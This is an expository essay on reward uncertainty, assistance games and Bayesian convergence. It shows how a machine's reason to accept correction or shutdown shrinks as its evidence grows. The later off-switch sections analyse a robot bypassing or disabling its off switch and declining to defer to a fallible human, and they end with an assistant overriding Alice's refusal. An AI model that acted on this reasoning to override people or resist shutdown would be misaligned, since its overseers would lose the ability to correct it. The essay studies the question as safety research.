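# Persistent Reward Uncertainty and Bayesian Confidence

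## Reward uncertainty and the question it raises

Reward uncertainty is the idea in AI safety of designing a machine to do what people want while leaving it unsure what that is. The machine treats people's words and actions as evidence of what they want. It also has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off, since someone who tries to switch it off has probably seen a mistake. But every choice, order and complaint adds evidence, and under Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities, enough evidence of the right kind can make the machine arbitrarily confident about what people want. If it defers to people only because it is unsure, its reason to defer weakens as it learns.

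### A robot that makes the morning drink

Suppose a household robot makes its owner coffee or tea each morning. A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If the owner prefers coffee, the function might assign 1 to a morning with coffee and 0 to a morning with tea, and the reverse for an owner who prefers tea. The *true reward* is the function that matches what the owner wants. The robot cannot look it up, so it assigns a probability to each function. The probabilities it starts with, before it has seen any evidence, are its *prior*, which might be one half for each function.

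One morning the owner makes coffee. Suppose people choose the drink they prefer nine times in ten and the other one the tenth time, out of distraction. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each function's prior by the probability of that choice under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Coffee gets 0.5 × 0.9 and tea gets 0.5 × 0.1, so the probability that the owner prefers coffee rises to 0.9. This *posterior* becomes the prior for the next morning. If the owner makes coffee again, the probability rises to about 0.988.

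The two functions make up the prior's *support*, the set of hypotheses to which it gives nonzero probability. If the owner would rather have hot chocolate, the robot will never learn this, however many mornings pass, because updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function it serves. One could run this method on a robot's owner and have the robot maximise the resulting reward function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in that plan. The first is that a robot that took over the owner's reward function would pursue coffee for itself. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Dylan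 Hadfield-Menell described a naive robot that watches its owner's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee, when it should have the owner's coffee ready. This flaw is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising reward *for the owner*, which it gets better at as it learns the owner's reward function.

The other, more fundamental flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently and ignores the robot. An owner with a new robot would do better to explain the steps aloud and show it where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

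### The assistance game

To allow for teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the situation as a two-player game with a shared payoff, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The broader class of games is now called *assistance games*, and Hadfield-Menell treats CIRL as the simplest of them.

The game has a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function R(s, h, r; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action h, the robot's action r and the parameter θ. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At the start, a random draw sets the first state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At every step, each player sees the state,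 picks an action and observes what the other did, and both receive the same reward. In the kitchen, θ is the owner's taste, and the robot earns 1 whenever the owner gets the drink they like.

The robot and the human both get more reward if the robot learns θ, so neither needs a separate incentive to learn or teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. Everything the robot has learned about its owner can therefore enter its decisions through that posterior, and whether it still has a reason to defer after a thousand mornings depends largely on what the posterior is by then. Because θ is static, evidence from the first morning still counts on the thousandth.

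Early models of this kind had around ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to roughly 10^400. Even that many possibilities would not guarantee lasting uncertainty, because about 1,330 yes-or-no answers would identify a single one if each answer halved the number remaining.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the CIRL paper, makes the general case for such designs. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model": people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, but Russell argues that outside the laboratory, people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with the wrong objective will act in advance to make sure it achieves that objective.

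If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the commercial example of recommendation systems that maximise engagement, which have promoted polarising and addictive content by optimising their stated objective well. Better optimisation makes this kind of failure worse, because a more capable system finds more of the gaps between the stated goal and the intended one.

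Russell's alternative, set out in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reprinted:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are".
3. Information about those preferences comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

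The safety argument rests on the principle of uncertainty. A machine that may be wrong about the goal can benefit from letting a human stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of this in *The Off-Switch Game*, for a one-step model with a human who chooses well. But the principle requires only that the machine be uncertain "initially", so it leaves open whether the uncertainty lasts.

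Designers cannot avoid this by cutting the machine off from further evidence either. Suppose the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.6 and can never learn anything more. It will make coffee every day, exactly like a robot with a fixed instruction to make coffee. Russell makes the general point that a machine that can receive no further evidence may average over the possible rewards and treat the average as a definite objective, which puts it back in the standard model. Uncertainty affects behaviour only if the machine can still learn. So the information that gives the machine a reason to listen also reduces its uncertainty.

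### Who asks for uncertainty that lasts

Much of the technical work requires uncertainty only at the start. In the CIRL paper, the robot "does not initially know" the reward function. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot is likewise "initially uncertain", this time about the payoffs of several people. One version of CIRL has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts without supervision. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of games in which a single time step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Becoming sure of the true reward does not count as a failure in any of these models.

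The strongest wording comes from people summarising Russell. Skeptic's *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible* (2020) describes machines that are "inherently uncertain" about human preferences, and the host of an Aventine podcast speaks of programming "a fundamental uncertainty" into them. Russell's own wording varies. His 2017 conference slides use "initially uncertain", while slides he showed in September 2020 omit "initially". The 2022 essay argues that machines will "necessarily be uncertain" about human objectives because those objectives are in people, not in the machines, but it later lists the machine's "initial uncertainty" among the things researchers must learn to formulate. These variations probably reflect emphasis rather than a change in doctrine.

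Russell's stated aim is more demanding than any of these phrases. He describes the problem as retaining power "forever" over entities far more powerful than their makers, and he used nearly the same words to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). Control that lasts forever needs a basis that lasts as long, and it is not obvious that initial uncertainty is such a basis. The argument from incomplete objectives shows that designers cannot write the true reward into the machine at the start, but it leaves open how much of that reward the machine could learn by watching people for ten years.

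In their off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who deliberately keeps a robot "always very uncertain" by programming it to treat whatever it observes of a customer's preferences as very noisy. In their calculations, the added uncertainty increased the robot's incentive to wait for the human. But the robot's work was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and became less valuable as uncertainty rose past that point. Securing a given incentive reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

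Filan put it to Hadfield-Menell that a machine learning from human behaviour must eventually learn all that the behaviour can teach it. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not hold if preferences drift. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) contains a formal counterpart to that reply, a repeated game in which the human's private state is indexed by round rather than fixed. Hadfield-Menell also conceded that people would arguably not need an off switch if the inference were set up correctly and the uncertainty were truly gone, which is a large assumption. In the same answer, Hadfield-Menell said it is probably a mistake to build systems that behave, in the limit, as fully rational agents.

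### Three claims about lasting uncertainty

"Lasting uncertainty" can mean three things. A machine is *never certain* if its probability for any one reward function always stays below 1. It is *never very confident* if that probability always stays below some lower ceiling, such as 0.95. It *always has a reason to defer* if leaving the decision to the human, including the decision to switch the machine off, always has a higher expected value than the best of its other options. The difference between those two values, Δ, is the machine's incentive to defer, so the third meaning requires Δ to stay above zero.

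A machine that is never very confident is also never certain, but a machine can be very confident without ever being certain. After two mornings, for example, the kitchen robot gives coffee a probability of 0.988.

Whether that robot has a reason to ask before it acts depends on the penalty for interrupting its owner as well as on the 0.988. If it makes coffee at once, its expected reward is 0.988. If it asks, and the owner always answers correctly, its reward is 1 minus the penalty. With no penalty, Δ, the gain from asking, is 0.012, so the robot has a small reason to ask. With a penalty of 0.05, Δ is −0.038, and the robot should make the coffee without asking. Never being certain therefore does not give a machine a lasting reason to defer.

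When the stakes are high, however, a machine can be extremely confident and still have good reason to defer. Suppose the robot is 99.9 percent sure that the owner wants a box of old letters thrown out. A tidy cupboard is worth 1, leaving the box is worth 0, and throwing out letters that the owner treasured is worth −100. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. Asking still subtracts 0.05, so its expected value is 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949. Δ is therefore 0.05, and the robot should ask.

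Even a robot that is very uncertain about the reward may have no reason to ask a human, because asking helps only if the answer carries information about it. If a robot is split evenly between coffee and tea, and the only person in the kitchen is a toddler who answers at random, the robot learns nothing by asking and still causes an interruption.

A robot may have a reason to defer even when it has no doubt about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may lack some fact about the world that the human has, and so choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. For example, the robot may be sure that the owner wants coffee, while only the owner knows that the coffee machine's wiring is faulty. Because this reason to defer comes from ignorance about the world, learning more about the owner's preferences would not remove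 it.

Russell's word "initially" doesn't commit him to any of the three claims. If "necessarily uncertain" describes the machine's whole working life, it amounts to *never certain*. Keeping power forever requires much more, either a machine that always has a reason to defer or some other arrangement with the same effect. The open questions are which of the three claims are compatible with Bayesian reasoning and which are necessary for safety.

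## How evidence raises a Bayesian's confidence

A robot that is "initially uncertain" about its owner's wishes may become nearly sure of them, and Bayes' rule determines how quickly. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in *odds*, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to its rival's. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes the rule as

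P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Their product is the posterior odds.

One strong clue can leave an unlikely hypothesis unlikely, though repeated clues have a much larger effect. In Liang's example, a medical test comes out positive 19 times as often in people who have a condition as in people who don't. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, a positive result raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16 percent.

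### Thirty mornings with oat milk

Suppose the kitchen robot starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that its owner prefers oat milk to cow's milk. Both cartons are always in the fridge. The robot's model assumes that each morning, independently of other days, a person has a 2/3 chance of taking the milk they prefer and a 1/3 chance of taking the other. A morning with oat milk therefore has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, which doubles the odds. If the owner takes oat milk every morning, the robot's belief changes as follows.

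| Mornings with oat milk | Odds that the owner prefers it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.02 to 1 | 0.506 |
| 20 | 1,049 to 1 | 0.99905 |
| 30 | 1,073,742 to 1 | 0.9999991 |

A more sceptical prior would delay this only slightly. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so a robot that started at odds of one to a million would need only about ten more mornings to reach the same confidence as one that started at one to a thousand.

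Real owners are less consistent. Someone who prefers oat milk would still take cow's milk on about one morning in three, and each of those mornings halves the odds. The odds therefore depend on how many more oat-milk mornings there are than cow's-milk mornings, and it would take about ninety ordinary mornings to raise them as much as thirty oat-milk mornings in a row. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rate for independent observations from a single source. The logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival grows, on average, by the *relative entropy* between them per observation, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the theory is true. In the milk example, this is a third of a doubling per morning. For the coffee drinker who takes the preferred drink nine times in ten, it is about two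 and a half doublings, so a dozen mornings would multiply the odds by about a billion.

### Why the probability never reaches 1

After n mornings of oat milk, the probability that the owner prefers cow's milk is 1,000 / (1,000 + 2ⁿ). After a hundred mornings it is about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, which is still above zero. No finite amount of evidence that is possible under both hypotheses can reduce the probability to zero, because multiplying finite odds by a finite number of finite likelihood ratios always gives finite odds.

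Evidence that is impossible under a hypothesis, however, permanently reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero. If the robot assumed that people who prefer oat milk *never* take cow's milk, seeing its owner take one carton of cow's milk would rule out the oat-milk hypothesis for good, even if the owner had picked up the wrong carton while half asleep.

The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against starting from such extremes. His *Cromwell's rule* is to give no hypothesis a prior of 0 or 1 unless it is logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese will be unmoved by an army of astronauts returning with samples of it. A prior of one in a million is enough to avoid this, since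 doubling the odds twenty times would make them about even.

Rounding can also break the rule by accident. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 when it is within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. A program that stored the robot's probability this way would record 1 after about 64 mornings of oat milk, and nothing the owner did afterward would change it. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids the problem.

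A robot that follows Cromwell's rule and never treats an observation as impossible will never be certain, but its confidence can still reach 0.9999991.

### Doob's theorem

The milk example has only two hypotheses, while a robot's reward function may be one of a great many. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a much more general result, for which Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies a complete proof. The true parameter θ comes from the prior, and the observations X₁, X₂, … are independent draws from one distribution, P_θ. The main condition is identifiability: if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′, so no two parameters predict exactly the same evidence. There are also technical conditions, which ordinary models meet. Then, for any neighbourhood B of the true parameter, however small,

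P(θ ∈ B | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

with probability 1, for all true parameters except perhaps a set whose prior probability is zero.

The proof first shows that unlimited data would identify θ, because the frequencies of the outcomes determine P_θ and no two parameters share a distribution. It then uses Doob's result that beliefs based on longer and longer finite records approach the belief based on the infinite record. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) includes a version of the theorem that also covers *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. If a quantity depends on the parameter and has finite variance under the prior, its posterior variance shrinks to zero.

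The theorem allows exceptions on a set of prior probability zero, and that set can be large. If a designer puts all the prior on a single value, every other value belongs to the exceptional set, so the theorem holds even though the robot learns nothing. Miller answers that a well-chosen prior makes the set very small. In a model with finitely many parameters, a prior density that is positive everywhere confines the exceptions to a set of zero volume. Miller concedes that the theorem cannot show whether any *particular* value is an exception, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also describes. With infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can be very large even when the prior looks sensible.

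This difficulty disappears if the designer can list the hypotheses one by one. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true theory then converges to 1 whenever its prior is positive, and that from some point on it stays the most probable theory. They consider this convergence useful for safety because it lets them derive an upper bound on the true probability that an action causes harm.

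Their proof requires independent draws from a single distribution, and they give an example in which the posterior fails to converge without them. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) contains another example, in which the observations are independent but come from different distributions. A household robot may well face such data, since its owner behaves differently when they have guests or a cold.

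### How fast the spread shrinks

Doob's theorem doesn't give the rate at which the posterior narrows, but the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does for parameters that vary continuously. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) traces the latter theorem to a case that Laplace proved in 1774. Suppose the robot wants to know the fraction θ of mornings on which its owner takes oat milk, and starts by treating every fraction as equally plausible. After n mornings, X of them with oat milk, its posterior is close to a bell curve with mean X/n and standard deviation √(θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n), where θ₀ is the true fraction. The standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. If the true fraction is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.04 after 100 mornings and 0.004 after 10,000.

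In general, the theorem has the form

θ given X₁, …, Xₙ ≈ Normal(θ̂ₙ, I(θ₀)⁻¹ / n).

Here θ̂ₙ is an efficient estimate from the data. I(θ₀) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the observations respond to a small change in θ. The approximation is close in that the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, tends to zero.

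The theorem needs stronger conditions than Doob's:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution in the model.
- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the true value is not on the edge of their range.
- The logarithm of the likelihood is smooth enough near the true value.
- The Fisher information is positive, so the data carry information about every parameter.
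- Statistical tests can separate the true value from distant ones.
- The prior has a density that is continuous and positive at the true value.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the smoothness conditions for models in which the log-likelihood and log-prior are concave, meaning they never curve upwards.

The prior does not appear in the limiting formula, so its influence fades as n grows, provided it gave some weight to the region around the true value. The robot's confidence is also justified, because when the conditions hold and n is large, an interval to which it assigns 95 percent probability contains the true value in about 95 percent of cases.

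A robot with a continuous posterior gives each exact value of θ a probability of zero, so it is never very confident in any one reward function. This offers no protection, because the robot can still be confident that θ lies in a narrow range. After 10,000 mornings, the robot in the last example is about 95 percent sure that the fraction lies within 0.008 of its estimate, and it would stock the fridge in much the same way for any value in that range. With continuous rewards, it makes more sense to measure the total probability of the reward functions that recommend the same action.

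### Different priors, similar forecasts

Perhaps a designer could preserve uncertainty by choosing a very different prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that limits how long such a choice can matter. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it for two agents who see the same observations. Let P and Q be the probabilities they assign to events in an endless sequence of observations. The theorem requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Then the largest disagreement about the future,

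dₙ = sup over future events D of |P(D | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(D | x₁, …, xₙ)|,

tends to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents expect to agree in the end. The observations need not be independent or come from a single distribution, and the hypotheses need not be identifiable.

QuantEcon simulated two agents who watched flips of a coin that came up heads 65 percent of the time. Before the first flip, one agent expected heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differed by about 0.01, while dₙ, which measures their disagreement over all future events, had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. For this coin, the guarantee of agreement comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because both agents gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

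Agreement can be slow. In another simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the first agent's prior, and the average dₙ was still 0.30 after 2,000 flips. The value of dₙ fell most slowly for coins that almost never came up heads, and the second agent's prior had given those coins very little probability.

Without absolute continuity, two agents may never agree. If one is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75, neither will ever change their mind, and dₙ stays at 1. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge.

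An unusual prior usually only delays a robot's confidence, unless the prior rules something out altogether. But Blackwell and Dubins's result is about forecasts of future observations, including general ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, applies it to the forecast that all ravens are black. Two robots could agree perfectly about what their owner will do and still disagree about why, if different reward functions predict the same behaviour.

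### A Bayesian expects to become more confident

A Bayesian expects new evidence to leave its belief unchanged on average. After its first morning, the coffee robot gives coffee a probability of 0.9. By its own model, the owner will make coffee tomorrow with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which would raise its belief to 0.988. The owner will make tea with probability 0.18, which would lower its belief to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.9, the same as the robot's current belief.

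Liang states the general rule that the expected posterior equals the prior, or E[P(A | X)] = P(A). A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. If the robot expected its probability to average 0.95 tomorrow, it would have reason to move to 0.95 today.

Its uncertainty, however, does have a predictable direction. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the coffee robot at 0.9. It would fall to 0.012 after a coffee morning and rise to 0.25 after a tea morning, and the weighted average of these is 0.055. The general rule is the law of total variance,

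E[Var(θ | X)] = Var(θ) − Var(E[θ | X]).

Since a variance is never negative, the expected posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance, and it is strictly lower whenever the evidence might shift the mean. Surprising evidence can still leave the robot less sure than before. This can't happen when the robot's beliefs and the noise both follow bell curves. Liang shows that each observation then reduces the variance by an amount that doesn't depend on the observed value.

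People who know more than the robot can also predict which way its probability will move. Someone who knows that the owner prefers coffee expects the robot's probability for coffee tomorrow to be 0.9 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94, while the robot expects it to be 0.9.

A coherent Bayesian that expects to receive informative evidence therefore also expects to become less uncertain, on average. To keep the robot at its present level of doubt, the designer would have to make the evidence uninformative, change the question, or abandon Bayesian updating.

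### The conditions that a resolution could deny

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to infer which of a finite list of reward functions is true will become arbitrarily confident in the right one if five conditions hold. A proposal for lasting uncertainty that keeps Bayes' rule must drop at least one of these conditions.

1. The truth is in the support. Leaving it out, as the kitchen robot's prior leaves out hot chocolate, does not guarantee lasting doubt. Bengio and colleagues note that belief then gathers on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, and Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews similar results for continuous parameters. The robot may simply grow confident in a false hypothesis.

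2. The hypotheses are identifiable. Suppose one owner loves the taste of coffee and another wants only the caffeine, but the robot would see the same behaviour from both. Every likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is then 1, and the odds stay where the prior put them.

3. The target is fixed. If the owner's taste drifts, observations from last year describe a preference that may no longer exist, and uncertainty can grow again between one observation and the next.

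4. The evidence keeps coming, and its total is unlimited. An endless stream of observations isn't enough. QuantEcon compares two hypotheses about a series of noisy measurements: under one, every measurement has a mean of 0, and under the other, the m-th has a mean of μₘ. With μₘ = 2/√m, the measurements become less and less informative but still settle the question in the end. With μₘ = 2/m, they never do. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the whole infinite series is worth, on average, slightly less than five doublings of the odds.

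5. The robot models the link between evidence and hypothesis correctly. Suppose a shop has run out of cow's milk, and the owner buys a month's supply of oat milk. Thirty mornings of oat milk then reflect a single purchase, which says little about the owner's taste. A robot that treats them as thirty independent choices will still end up at a million to one.

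## Why uncertainty makes a machine defer, and how the reason weakens

As a robot becomes more confident about what its owner wants, it has less to gain by leaving a decision to the owner. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is simple enough to show the exact size of this decrease.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

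- It can act at once, which yields U. This option covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U]. The best alternative is worth E[U] or 0, whichever is larger, so the incentive to defer is

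Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0} = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}.

The first term in the final bracket compares waiting with acting at once. It is the harm the human prevents by blocking bad actions, minus the benefit lost when the human blocks good ones. The second term compares waiting with switching off. The first term is smaller when the robot expects the action to be good, and the second is smaller when it expects the action to be bad.

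Waiting can help only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, might hit the off switch, so the action goes ahead with probability p regardless of U. Waiting then has expected value pE[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. Putting this rule into the formula gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

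Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, both terms are positive, and waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off. This holds even if the robot is 99.9999 percent sure that the action is good. So in this game, a robot that is never certain of the *sign* of U always has a reason to defer. If it is sure that its owner would enjoy the hotel and unsure only how much, Δ is zero.

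In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through a hotel example from Russell. An assistant called Rob thinks that booking an expensive hotel for Alice is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice says yes, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. The difference, Δ, is 8, which equals the expected loss that Alice's veto prevents, since there is a 40 percent chance that it avoids an average loss of 20.

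Now suppose Rob knows Alice better and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to a theorem on the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good considered someone who must choose among several acts and can first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence E is true. If f stands for an act and its payoff, then

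Σ p(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and each maximum over the available acts. The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The act that looks best now will still be available after the evidence arrives, so choosing the best act in the light of each piece of evidence must do at least as well on average. Learning has a positive value only if some of the possible evidence would change the choice.

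In the off-switch game, the robot learns the sign of U from the human's answer. A robot that expects a yes almost every time gains almost nothing on average from asking, because only a no would change what it does.

Good's theorem applies only if learning is free and does not alter the available acts or their payoffs. The learner must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

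### How quickly the incentive shrinks

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ. With a perfectly rational human, Theorem 1 gives

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. If the mean is 1, the incentive falls as follows.

| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
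|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the last row requires sixteen times as many observations as the first, and Δ falls by a factor of about 47,000 between them.

With a finite list of reward functions, Δ shrinks in proportion to the probability that the robot is wrong. For the robot that saw its owner choose oat milk every morning, suppose pouring the preferred milk is worth 1 and pouring the other is worth −1. If the owner would correct any mistake, Δ equals the robot's probability that the owner prefers cow's milk, which is about 0.00095 after twenty mornings and 0.0000009 after thirty.

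None of these numbers is zero, so the robot should still ask in every case if asking doesn't reduce the reward. If asking reduces the reward by 0.001, a thousandth of the action's expected value, the robot in the table stops asking once its standard deviation falls below about 0.41. Reaching that level takes about six times as many observations as reaching a standard deviation of 1. With higher stakes, as with the box of old letters, the robot would keep asking for longer.

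In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a human's utilities from a list of the human's choices, with a penalty for each further message. They prove that if the robot has no uncertainty left, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who value an off switch should not penalise a robot for communicating with them.

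### Humans who make mistakes

Human error has a similar effect to a cost of asking, and it can be larger. Consider first a robot that is certain of U. The definition of Δ gives

Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = Uπ(U) if U < 0.

The paper prints the conditions for these two cases the wrong way round. Neither expression can be positive. If the human never makes a mistake, both are zero, and the robot does equally well by waiting or by doing the right thing itself. If the human would block a good action worth 1 just 2 percent of the time, Δ is −0.02, and the robot does better by not waiting.

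For a robot whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 of the paper gives

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The proof substitutes a property of the normal distribution, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], into the definition of Δ.

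The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to block bad actions than good ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. As the robot learns, σ² goes to zero, and so does the first term. The second term approaches |μ| times the human's error rate, which does not go to zero. So if the human sometimes makes mistakes about the action in question, the robot will prefer not to defer once it is confident enough.

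That level can be surprisingly low. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who compares the two options with a random error that follows a bell curve. Suppose μ is still 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the human would wrongly block an action worth 1 about 2.3 percent of the time. Δ is then 0.054 when the robot's standard deviation is 1, and −0.027 when it is 0.5. Δ crosses zero when the robot's standard deviation is about 0.75, at which point the robot still assigns a 9 percent probability to the action being harmful.

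Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly different model of error, in which π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A human with β near zero is almost perfectly rational, and one with a very large β chooses at random. In both models, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes decline to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

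A robot may also act as if it were certain merely because its software keeps no record of its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy choices and estimated the human's utilities from them. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network would, but it deferred in some simulations when it used any of three methods that keep a distribution over utilities.

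The same calculation works for beliefs of any shape. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of waiting for an arbitrary belief and arbitrary error rates. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad, each weighted by its probability. If the human's answer is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL, while acting at once is worth G − L. When the robot expects the action to be good, it should therefore wait only if

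e < L / (G + L).

For Rob's first belief about the hotel, G is 18 and L is 8, so asking Alice is worthwhile if fewer than about 31 percent of her answers are wrong. For the second belief, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the limit drops to 1.2 percent. For the three bell curves in the table, the limits are about 7 percent, 0.4 percent and one in 560,000.

### Listening without deferring

Neth argues that errors of this kind are common. Rob may mishear Alice, or Alice may hide what she wants for strategic reasons or deceive herself. An advanced machine with an accurate picture of human psychology would assign these possibilities some probability, and then Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that it will defer.

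Neth explains the apparent conflict with Good's theorem by distinguishing deferring from learning. Rob satisfies all of the theorem's conditions and so should value free information. But a robot that learns Alice's answer can still do whatever it likes, whereas deferring requires it to do what she says. Suppose 2 percent of answers are wrong and Rob holds the second belief. Deferring is worth 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book either way.

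Rob takes Alice's refusal into account but still books the hotel, because she could gain much more than she is likely to lose. After hearing no, he should think it 84 percent likely that she really dislikes the hotel. But if he books it, she loses only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gains 45 if she likes it, so the expected value of booking is still about 2.8.

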